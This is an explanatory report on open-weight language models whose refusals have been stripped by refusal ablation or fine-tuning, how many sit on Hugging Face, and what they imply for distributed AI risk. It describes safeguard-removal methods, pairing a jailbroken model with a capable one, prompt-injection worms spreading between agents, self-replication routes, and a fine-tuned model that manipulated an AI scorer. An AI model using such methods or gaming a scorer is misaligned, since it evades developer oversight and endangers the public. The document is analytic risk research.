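# Open-weight AI models with their safeguards removed, and what they show about distributed AI risk

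## Open weights, modified copies and removed safeguards

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machine, change it and publish the changed version without telling the developer. Most changes are ordinary, such as adapting the model to a language, a profession or a smaller computer. But some people alter a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, then upload it to the same websites that carry the original. In May, WXXI News (2026) reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, listed over 6,000 copies altered this way by one popular method alone. These copies have many makers and no common owner, so they are a test case for the idea that serious harm from AI could come from many separate systems rather than from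 one.

### What publishing the weights permits

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which output follows from which input. WXXI News likens them to the knobs and dials on a machine. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the output. When training ends, the numbers are saved in a file, which together with a fairly small amount of code for running it makes up the model. The model's ability to do chemistry and its tendency to apologise both depend on these numbers.

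The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, arranges models on a scale by how much their developers release. Outsiders cannot use the models at one end at all. Next come models that people use through an app or a programming interface, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, and then open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are available to download. At the far end, developers also publish the training data and code and put no limits on their use. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the data and training code private, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does. The distinction hardly matters to anyone who wants to modify a model, because they need only the weights to do so.

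A hosted model runs only on computers that the developer or a business partner controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, fix a fault for everybody at once, or withdraw the model altogether. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hosted model with an open-weight one, both from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they already had. OpenAI's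 *gpt-oss model card* warned at the time that determined attackers could train the models out of their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Hosted services also run separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the model can switch them off. The only safeguard left is then whatever caution training has built into the weights.

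A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier for casual users, but it does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

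None of these authors concludes that developers should stop publishing weights. Even the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse that says open releases could be catastrophically irreversible, calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field. Open models let outside researchers check a company's claims, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let people adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect. The freedom to modify the models makes these benefits possible, but it also lets people remove the safeguards.

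### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue text of nearly any kind. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, their judgements train a second model to score answers, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from examples of preferred and rejected answers. With either method, if people consistently prefer refusals to requests for bomb recipes, the model becomes much more likely to refuse such requests.

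Both methods store refusals as patterns in the model's weights, not as a separate list of forbidden topics or a separate lock, so further changes to the weights can undo them. Sokhansanj reports that in 2024 one team removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

Removing safeguards by changing the weights differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks a model into answering something it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a role-play. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so each new conversation starts with the safeguards in place. The user has to find wording that works, and the host of a closed model can block that wording once it becomes known. A change to the weights is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads that file gets a model that complies with plainly worded requests, and they need no skill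 to use it. The change lasts unless someone who has the file chooses to train the refusals back in.

### The kinds of derivative

A derivative is any model made by changing, combining or compressing published weights. The source model is the version the developer released. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation page lists four relations between a derivative and its source: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version.

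A fine-tune is a model trained further on new examples. An adapter stores the result of that training in a small add-on file instead of a whole new model. Fine-tuning can have a benign purpose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that the company fine-tuned gpt-oss into a pair of models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that classify content according to a written policy. Other people fine-tune models on examples of compliance to reduce their refusals. Research that Tse and colleagues cite found that training on common, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. The term "safeguard-removed model" covers only deliberate removal, so a population of such models excludes copies whose safeguards were weakened by accident.

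Refusal ablation edits a model's weights directly to erase the internal signal that leads it to refuse. Its users call it "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The method is based on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in that space on which refusal depended. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, with minimal effect on its other capabilities. The model also refused harmless instructions when they added the direction, which indicates that the signal produces refusals and does not merely accompany them.

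A later paper, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that several independent directions, and whole regions of the space, govern refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also finds distinct directions for different categories of refusal. However, pushing a model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected how it refused. The mechanism is therefore more complex than "one signal", although manipulating one signal is still roughly all it takes to switch refusals off. The method may work less cleanly on the very largest models, where it often degrades performance, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article.

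A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually in the hope of joining their strengths. If one of those models has lost its refusals, the merged model can lose them too, even if its maker gave no thought to safeguards.

A "quantized" model is a compressed copy that stores the same model's weights at lower numerical precision. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Using 4 bits instead shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so a model that needed a server may fit on a home computer. The copy loses some accuracy, though Sokhansanj judges that enough remains for most practical uses. Models with their safeguards removed often reach users in this compressed form, although compression does not itself remove safeguards.

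Hugging Face's scheme has no separate category for refusal ablation and relies largely on what uploaders choose to declare. A derivative can also be of several kinds at once, such as a compressed version of a merge that includes a refusal-ablated copy.

### One model's route to a laptop

Suppose a company trains a 14-billion-parameter model called Tern, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and tests it. Tern and the people in its history are invented. The company then uploads the weights, a file of about 28 gigabytes, to Hugging Face under a licence that forbids harmful use. After that, it can see how many times the model has been downloaded but not much else.

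A hobbyist downloads Tern, erases the refusal signal and uploads the result under a new name. Weeks later a second hobbyist, who writes fiction and finds refusals tiresome, merges this copy with another fine-tune of Tern that produces better dialogue. A redistributor (an account that republishes other people's models) compresses the merge to about 7 gigabytes and saves it in a file format for consumer hardware. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages people to publish compressed versions like this one in separate repositories, so that users with little computing power can run them. The redistributor may process many models this way and may not have tried this one.

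Then a student downloads the compressed file to a laptop and runs it offline. Even if the company required people to log in before downloading Tern, the student may not have had to. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who rehost a model do not necessarily keep its login requirement.

The company then discovers that Tern gives dangerously wrong advice about drug doses, and it publishes a corrected version. The correction will reach the student by the same route only if the first hobbyist modifies the new version, the second redoes the merge, the redistributor compresses it again, and the student notices and downloads it. None of these people has any obligation to the company, and some may have lost interest in the project months ago. As Tse and colleagues point out, fixes to open-weight models work only if people downstream choose to adopt them. Hugging Face could delete the redistributor's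 page to stop new downloads from there, but the student's copy would keep running.

A longer chain also means more people who could have secretly added something to the model, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. Casper and colleagues list this as a hazard of models that pass through many hands, along with the difficulty of establishing who is accountable for a harm.

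### Capability, refusal and disposition

The student's copy of Tern has lost most of the refusals in the company's version. It is probably a little less capable because of compression, and the merge may also have changed what it can do. Removing refusals does not add chemistry that the model never learned, and a small model that agrees to everything can still produce confident nonsense.

Disposition is harder to define. The Combating Terrorism Center article uses the word for a model's willingness to cooperate with a request, which makes it nearly the opposite of refusal. Discussing distributed risk requires a broader definition that covers any stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as caution, optimism or readiness to deceive. Two models that comply with every request in a test could still differ in how honestly or cautiously they carry out the work.

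In practice, models sometimes warn about a request without refusing it. The same article describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Consistent with this, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that Llama and Qwen models internally represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it, and that the two do not always match. A model without refusals may therefore still register that a request is harmful, though that may not change its answer.

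A disposition created by the edit is easy to confuse with one that the model already had but its refusals kept hidden. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism consortium in Nebraska, described to NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, the "bubbly persona" of some refusal-ablated models, which responded enthusiastically to the idea of making a bomb. The edit could have created that enthusiasm, or it could just as easily be the ordinary cheerfulness of a commercial assistant, which had not appeared in response to such requests before because the model refused them. Only a comparison with the source model on the same requests could distinguish the two explanations. A compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out, could not.

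### Three open questions

The risks depend on how much these models differ in disposition from their source models and from one another. If most of the thousands of copies descend from a few source models, they could behave very much alike. They would then form a monoculture, in which one flaw affects most of the copies. Tse and colleagues warn of "correlated and cascading failures" where many applications rely on a few open models. If the copies differ a great deal, tests of one reveal little about the next.

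Several parties in Tern's history might still be able to correct the modified copies, including the company, Hugging Face, the redistributor and the student, but each could act on only part of the problem.

Distributed risk is the risk of large-scale harm from many separate AI systems. Arguments for it also assume things about what the systems can do and how their effects add up, so a large number of uncorrectable copies is not enough to show that the risk is more realistic. Tse and colleagues deliberately left loss of control out of their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

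## What arguments about distributed AI risk assume

People who warn of distributed risk may mean any of three scenarios. In the weakest-link scenario, one dangerous system or user among thousands is enough to cause the harm. In the cumulative scenario, many systems of modest ability do harm together, although nobody planned it. In the replication scenario, systems keep running and copy themselves with no one operating them. These scenarios depend on different assumptions, so the existence of thousands of models that do not refuse requests could make one much more believable without affecting another.

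### One bad system or user among many

Suppose ten thousand people have a model that would help them make a weapon, and almost none of them ever ask it to. The outcome still depends on the worst of them, however well the other 9,999 behave.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. One of them separates harm that a single agent causes from harm that arises between several parties and can't be traced to any one of them. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fall in the single-agent category because a person intends harm and a capable model helps them cause it by a fairly direct path. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way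 with one system. By that rule, the weakest-link scenario would not count as a multi-agent risk, because it doesn't require the systems to interact. It is distributed only in the sense that a large population offers more chances of a bad case.

The scenario requires a model that is capable of the dangerous task, and removing refusals does not add that capability. Combining models may be a way around this. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) divided harmful tasks between Claude 3 Opus, which was more capable but more likely to refuse, and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B, which was less capable but would comply. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, and the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time. Both models are old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The division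 of labour matters more, because it means the model without safeguards need not be the skilled one. The company hosting the capable model may still have a chance to notice the pattern of requests.

### Harm that nobody planned

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a future "production web". Competing technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that managers hand over most of their jobs to it, and firms that don't do the same fall behind. The automated firms start to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities, and they switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose the paper trail. Because people get plenty of cheap goods, it is hard to persuade a court that the firms have harmed anyone. By the time everyone can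 see that the firms are pursuing the wrong objectives, people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The firms then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of dropping out, but the ending is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. In the production web, competition to produce more pushes everyone in the same direction. Aligning or shutting down one system or company may therefore fail to stop the process, and could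 even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

The story is weakest in explaining why the software would keep operating this way. Critch describes its true objectives as opaque and tuned for productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment in each system. A critic can fairly ask why a system that really served its shareholders would let their drinking water run out. One answer is that each board tells its system to move faster and consult less because rival boards have already done so, and a board that stopped alone would fall behind. The systems then all follow their instructions and still produce a result that no board wanted. On that reading, the main problem is that people fail to agree, and AI makes the failure happen faster and harder to reverse.

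Two small experiments by Hammond and colleagues show how individually harmless behaviour can add up to harm. In the first, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which have drivers pull to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40. In the second, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The first failure came from differences between models, but the second involved only one model, so cumulative harm can arise whether the systems are varied or alike.

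*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines hypothetical cases in electricity grids and social welfare. In some, trading agents follow one another and cause violent price swings, and in others, agents collude on energy prices without any explicit agreement. Hammond and colleagues also consider groups that behave as if they had a goal that no member has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could plan. They called this speculative in 2025, and the cumulative scenario does not depend on it.

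Whether a model will give out bomb recipes doesn't affect any of these cases. Published weights matter only a little more, because they would make the systems harder to recall. But the production web keeps running because people need what it makes, and they would need it just as much if every system in it ran on its developer's own computers.

### Systems that keep running and spread

In the replication scenario, an AI system obtains computing power, starts copies of itself there and keeps running without human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists persistence as one of six conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by an autonomous system, along with capability, autonomy, access, strategic competence and weak safeguards.

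Sienicki and Sienicki give the usual argument for why a system might spread. Staying in operation and gaining resources can help with almost any task, so a system might pursue them without valuing them for their own sake. They add that this argument is conditional and does not imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. A person could also tell a system to copy itself and then lose interest, or lose control of it. A model without refusals would be more likely to follow that instruction, so removing safeguards is relevant to this scenario even if the model has no inclination of its own to spread.

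Computer worms spread without anyone steering them, and similar attacks have worked on language models. Hammond and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2024) used one doctored image to spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, twenty steps would cover a million. Lee and Tiwari (2024) got a similar effect with plain text, which each compromised agent passed on to others.

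In those experiments, an instruction spread between agents that were already running. A model that copies itself has to move its weights, which can take up many gigabytes, and find a machine able to run them. It would then have to keep access to that machine, probably by paying for it or by hiding. Researchers have begun to test how far open-weight agents can get with these steps. Publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle, because anyone, including an AI agent, can then download them. A hosted model would first have to get its own weights out of the developer's computers.

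### What each scenario requires

| | Weakest link | Cumulative harm | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of disposition | One outlier is enough, and it can be a model or a user | Not required | One system that starts copying is enough |
| No point of correction | Only until the harmful act is done | For years, though economic dependence can produce this without open weights | For as long as the copies run |
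| Sufficient capability | High, but only at the dangerous task | Modest in each system | High across many tasks, including finding and keeping computers |
| Access to tools | Limited, since the user can do the practical work | Wide, such as authority to trade, sign contracts or run equipment | Wide, such as accounts, money and remote machines |
| Independent or shared failure | Independent failures raise the odds of one bad case | Shared failures, or errors that pass from system to system | Shared, because copies inherit the same flaw |

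A population of modified models on home computers fits the weakest-link column best. The cumulative scenario requires models with the authority to trade or run equipment, which most of these models don't have. The replication scenario requires much more ability than a compressed model on a laptop is likely to have, though this may not be true of the larger open-weight models.

### A thousand systems

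The last row of the table matters more than it may seem to. Take 1,000 systems and give each a 0.001 chance of having a dangerous disposition. If the chances are independent, each system has a 0.999 chance of being safe, and the chance that all of them are safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one dangerous system is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63 percent.

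Now suppose that the 1,000 systems are really five groups of 200 identical copies. There are only five independent chances for something to go wrong, so the figure is

1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 percent.

But if one group is dangerous, all 200 of its members are dangerous at once. The expected number of dangerous systems is one whether there are 1,000 independent systems (1,000 × 0.001 = 1) or five groups of 200 (5 × 0.001 × 200 = 1).

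Which population is worse depends on how many dangerous systems it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, as in the weakest-link scenario, the independent population is more than a hundred times as likely to produce a disaster. If it takes ten acting at the same time, the five groups are the greater risk. Their chance of containing ten or more dangerous systems is still 0.5 percent, compared with about one in nine million for 1,000 independent systems. If every dangerous system adds the same amount of harm, the two populations cause equal harm on average, but the harm from the five groups is rarer and larger when it occurs.

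Diversifying models is common advice. Hammond and colleagues suggest it as one remedy because agents that run on a few similar models could fail together. Diversity does protect against a single flaw that takes down every system, but it also makes a population more likely to contain one unusually bad member. It makes testing harder too. An inspector who examines one system from each of the five groups has in effect examined all 1,000, whereas independent systems would need 1,000 separate examinations.

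These figures are illustrative. The 0.001 chance of a dangerous disposition is an assumption, and real models are neither fully independent nor identical. With 50 independent groups of 20 identical models, the chance that at least one model has the disposition would be about 5 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how related the models are, which researchers can at least partly measure. Related models can also be alike in some traits but not others. Two models with a common ancestor might share a weakness to some trick prompt and still differ in how cautious they are.

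### Obedience and harmful aims

The thousands of safeguard-removed models can't simply be added to this calculation as if each were a separate chance of a harmful AI, because a missing refusal is not a harmful aim. A model that no longer refuses does more of what its user asks. Whether it provides a bread recipe or tries to help with a poison, the aim comes from the user.

Sienicki and Sienicki make the same separation, observing that human misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended. Darius and colleagues went further in December 2025, writing that no existing software agents set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. Their claim counts against the idea that removing a model's refusals uncovers a hostile purpose, but a system with an assigned goal can still choose harmful means of reaching it.

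If models mostly do as their users wish, variety among users may matter more than variety among models. Give 1,000 people the same perfectly obedient model, and suppose each has a 0.001 chance of wanting to use it for something terrible. The chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent again, even though the models are all alike. If the model had kept its refusals and they stopped nine such people in ten, the figure would fall to about 9.5 percent. But refusals reduce the risk only while people can't easily find a capable copy without them, and a single such copy can serve all 1,000. The danger then depends more on how capable the best available copy is and who wants it than on the number of copies, although extra copies do make it harder to take the model out of circulation.

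But changing a model for one purpose can also change it in ways that nobody intended. Hammond and colleagues treat dispositions as traits that can be largely independent of a system's assigned goals and still affect how it pursues them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate language models. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases, and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that humans would do the scoring.

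The model cheated without being asked, so this is an example of extra training leading to bad conduct that no user requested. The example is limited because the documents had taught the model the trick, the researchers had given it a reason to aim for a high score, and the change came from fine-tuning, which may have quite different side effects from refusal ablation.

Even a modest difference in disposition can matter when many AI systems interact. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of language models play a repeated game in which cooperation benefits everyone but each player has an incentive to hold back. Successful strategies passed from one generation of players to the next. Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 models started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini models were often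 below 60 percent. The models had similar capabilities at the outset, and a group could do badly without any of its members having a harmful aim. The models came from three companies, so the result doesn't show how much the derivatives of one source model differ.

Unintended changes probably matter least for the weakest-link scenario, where a malicious user already intends harm and needs only a model that complies. They could matter a good deal for cumulative harm. A slight loss of caution would be hard to notice in one model, but the effects could add up if 200 copies shared it and were all doing real work. For replication, the worrying change would be a tendency to keep running after the user has gone. Obedience offers little protection in that case, because nobody is left to tell the model to stop.

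### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons (the Delphi method). Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical mitigations in place, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

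Multi-agent risk was not among the five risks that the experts considered most severe under business as usual, or among the five that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. But the study's categories don't match the three scenarios, so this may not mean that the experts worry less about distributed harm than about other kinds. "Weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, includes most of the weakest-link scenario and was among the five most severe. So was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems. This is close to the pressure behind the production web, and the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe. A system's ability to spread itself falls under "dangerous capabilities", which tied with competitive dynamics for the highest average severity and was given a 21.5 percent chance.

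Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They add that the experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. An expert who expected a $100 billion financial loss and one who expected a million deaths would both have predicted a catastrophe.

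## How many modified models there are and who makes them

Nobody keeps a register of safeguard-removed models. Uploaders to Hugging Face describe their models largely as they please, so anyone who wants a count has to search the site and decide which results qualify. Researchers have published three large surveys, with totals of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360. Compressed copies of other models make up about half of the first total and most of the other two, and one survey includes models that never had safeguards. A few thousand is a better estimate of the number of different models.

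### Three surveys of Hugging Face

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used a script to find models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". Sokhansanj then discarded models that don't generate text and kept the doubtful cases. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. A repository is a page on the site and its files, and usually holds one model. These made up about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on the site at the time.

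Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked at how models are related because many models' descriptions were incomplete. They collected 17,104 text models and 1,309 training datasets and made a graph linking each one to whatever people had made from it. For training examples, they used 1,218 models that uploaders or a directory called uncensored and 1,218 whose developers described safety training. They then trained a neural network to label the rest, using each model's description and those of the models and datasets linked to it. For example, one model's page didn't mention safeguards but listed a training dataset that contained harmful answers, so the model probably had no safeguards. The network identified 11,598 models as uncensored as of 1 July 2025.

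However, the graph did not cover all of Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found most of their 17,104 candidates by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), so their method is better at deciding which search results qualify than at finding models that nobody has labelled.

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 terms, some Chinese or Japanese, and going through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's model GPT-5 sorted them into 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets meant for harmful training, and rejected the remaining 5,367 as irrelevant. An "original" here is a model whose maker deliberately removed the safeguards, by refusal ablation, fine-tuning or a similar method.

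| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to September 2025 | Up to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Basis for inclusion | Keywords and filtering rules | Description and relations to other models | GPT-5's reading of each candidate |
| Models | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,182, plus 178 datasets |
| Compressed copies | About 4,600 | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Models without the copies | About 4,000 | About 2,950 | About 4,000 |

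### Repositories and distinct models

The modified copies of the invented model Tern filled three repositories but included only two new models, because the third copy was a compressed version of the second. All three surveys would count three models if the right words appeared on each page. If the second hobbyist had called the merge "Tern Storyteller" and never mentioned refusals, a keyword search would probably have missed it.

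Without compressed copies, the three surveys each come to roughly 3,000 to 4,000 models. Some of this agreement is luck, because 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024 but searched several months later than the others. The table's figure for Sokhansanj is approximate because it treats every repository with files in GGUF, a format for home computers, as a compressed copy.

The smaller number is more useful for estimating how likely it is that at least one of these models is dangerous, because a compressed copy adds no independent chance. Even 4,000 originals and merges would overstate the number of independent chances, because two people who apply the same tool to the same source model may get nearly identical results.

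### Role-play models and models that never refused

Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "role-play", so the total would include a fine-tune that plays fictional characters but still refuses to explain bomb-making. Not everyone who wants a model to role-play also wants it to stop refusing, but the overlap is certainly large. Lin and colleagues found that the makers of 3,446 models, about 30 percent of the total, advertised sexual role-play. Sokhansanj published data showing which term matched each repository, so someone could recount without the role-play terms.

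The count by Lin and colleagues has a more serious problem, because they define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether or not anybody removed them. Their list therefore includes base models, which have not had the further training that teaches an assistant to refuse. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, tops the list with almost 20 million downloads. Lin and colleagues themselves say it has no moderation mechanisms. The list also includes GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, which are base models from before ChatGPT.

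None of these five models has had its safeguards removed. Together they account for about 50 million downloads, more than Sokhansanj tracked for all 8,608 repositories. The download figures from Lin and colleagues therefore largely reflect the popularity of ordinary base models rather than demand for models without safeguards. The effect on the number of models is harder to judge because, although there are few original base models, the list may also include their many compressed or further-trained versions.

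Some of the derivatives don't fit either description neatly. One model on the list is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its maker trained on conversations with the refusals deliberately deleted. The base model had no safeguards to lose, and the maker chose data that would not teach it any. A user would find it hard to tell this model from one that had lost its refusals. But it is useless for studying whether removing safeguards changes a model's disposition, because there is no version with safeguards to compare it with.

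### Errors in the sorting

Lin and colleagues tested their network on models it had not seen, and its output matched their labels about 99 percent of the time. Keyword matching matched the labels 74 percent of the time, and a Llama model given each description matched them 85 percent of the time. But the labels came largely from what uploaders and developers had written, so the test measured agreement with descriptions rather than with how the models behaved. In one error, the network classed Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety, as uncensored, apparently because its page carried a disclaimer about unpredictable output.

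They also put harmful questions to 84 of the models classed as uncensored and concluded that all of them deserved the label. This supports the classification, though the sample was not random. They drew 12 models developed by each of four methods and added the models those were made from, whereas three-quarters of the full list are compressed copies. A model's answers also don't show whether it once refused such questions or never did.

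10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the candidates once, with no human check, and did not measure how often it was wrong. If it misplaced one candidate in twenty, nearly 900 repositories would be in the wrong group. Confusing originals with compressed copies would matter most, because the company's figures for growth and copying both depend on that distinction.

### Growth before and after the automated tool

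From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 original safeguard-removed models a month, according to 10a Labs. People then began using a free tool by the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates refusal ablation. Over the next four and a half months, the average rose to about 338 models a month.

The method used to require someone who understood a model's internal workings and could write the code to change them. Financial Times journalists used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware, according to their report, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (as republished in The Irish Times, 2026). Weidmann told the journalists he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

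10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5 percent of that month's originals. In early 2026 the share was 54 percent. If it was about 55 percent throughout, the tool accounts for about 185 of the 338 models a month and everything else for about 150. That is still well above the earlier 89, so either other methods were growing too or some of the unattributed models also came from the tool. The second is quite possible, because 38 percent of all the originals in the survey have no information about the specific tool or technique. Labelling could also have inflated the increase. A keyword search will find more models made with the tool if its users mention it more reliably than earlier makers mentioned their methods.

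The number of modified models was already growing before the tool existed. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that growth was fastest in late 2024 and had slowed by mid-2025, and he attributed the slowdown to a shortage of notable new source models. The tool's effect looks smaller on the broadest measure. 10a Labs' survey found that uploads, apparently including copies, peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. That is not much above Lin and colleagues' count from a year earlier, which used a looser definition.

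WXXI News reports a much steeper rise for refusal-ablated models alone, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. The later figure almost certainly includes compressed copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals made by any method by early March. At 338 more a month, that total would have reached roughly 4,400 by the end of May.

The shift in method is more credible than the exact growth rate. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues could attribute 548 models to refusal ablation and 1,620 to training or fine-tuning. By May 2026, refusal-ablated models outnumbered those altered in other ways, according to research from the counterterrorism consortium in Nebraska that WXXI News cites. The shift matters for how modified models behave, because the two methods may have different side effects, and results from fine-tuned models may not apply to most of the copies people now publish.

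Weidmann's own figures are larger still. He told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool and downloaded them 13 million times. The survey by 10a Labs implies that people had made only about 800 original models with the tool by early March. His count could include compressed copies, or use of the tool could have accelerated in the spring. The AI security company Alice provides some evidence for the second explanation. It reported in April that interest in the tool on the code-sharing site GitHub had risen steeply after February. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) notes that 17,800 users had starred it by then. However, a star is only a bookmark, and Alice sells protection against this sort of threat. Weidmann also has an interest in showing that his tool is popular.

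*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of Weidmann's tool. That is barely more than the May figure from WXXI News, which covered only refusal-ablated models. At the rate of early 2026, two months should have added nearly 2,000 uploads. Growth may have slowed, or the two searches may have worked differently, so the press figures can't safely be combined to show a trend.

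### The people who remove the safeguards

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that remove safeguards, which it calls "producers." About 61 percent had published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31 percent of the originals, an average of about 49 each. One of these producers used the automated tool to modify models from 72 source families in 79 days. Another has fine-tuned models on data without refusals since January 2024, long before the tool existed.

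The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 after the tool appeared. Just under half of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used fine-tuning, as one would expect when a second model takes hardly any extra effort. This also suggests that a growing share of the models come from people who never had to study what they were changing and may have little idea whether anything besides the refusals changed.

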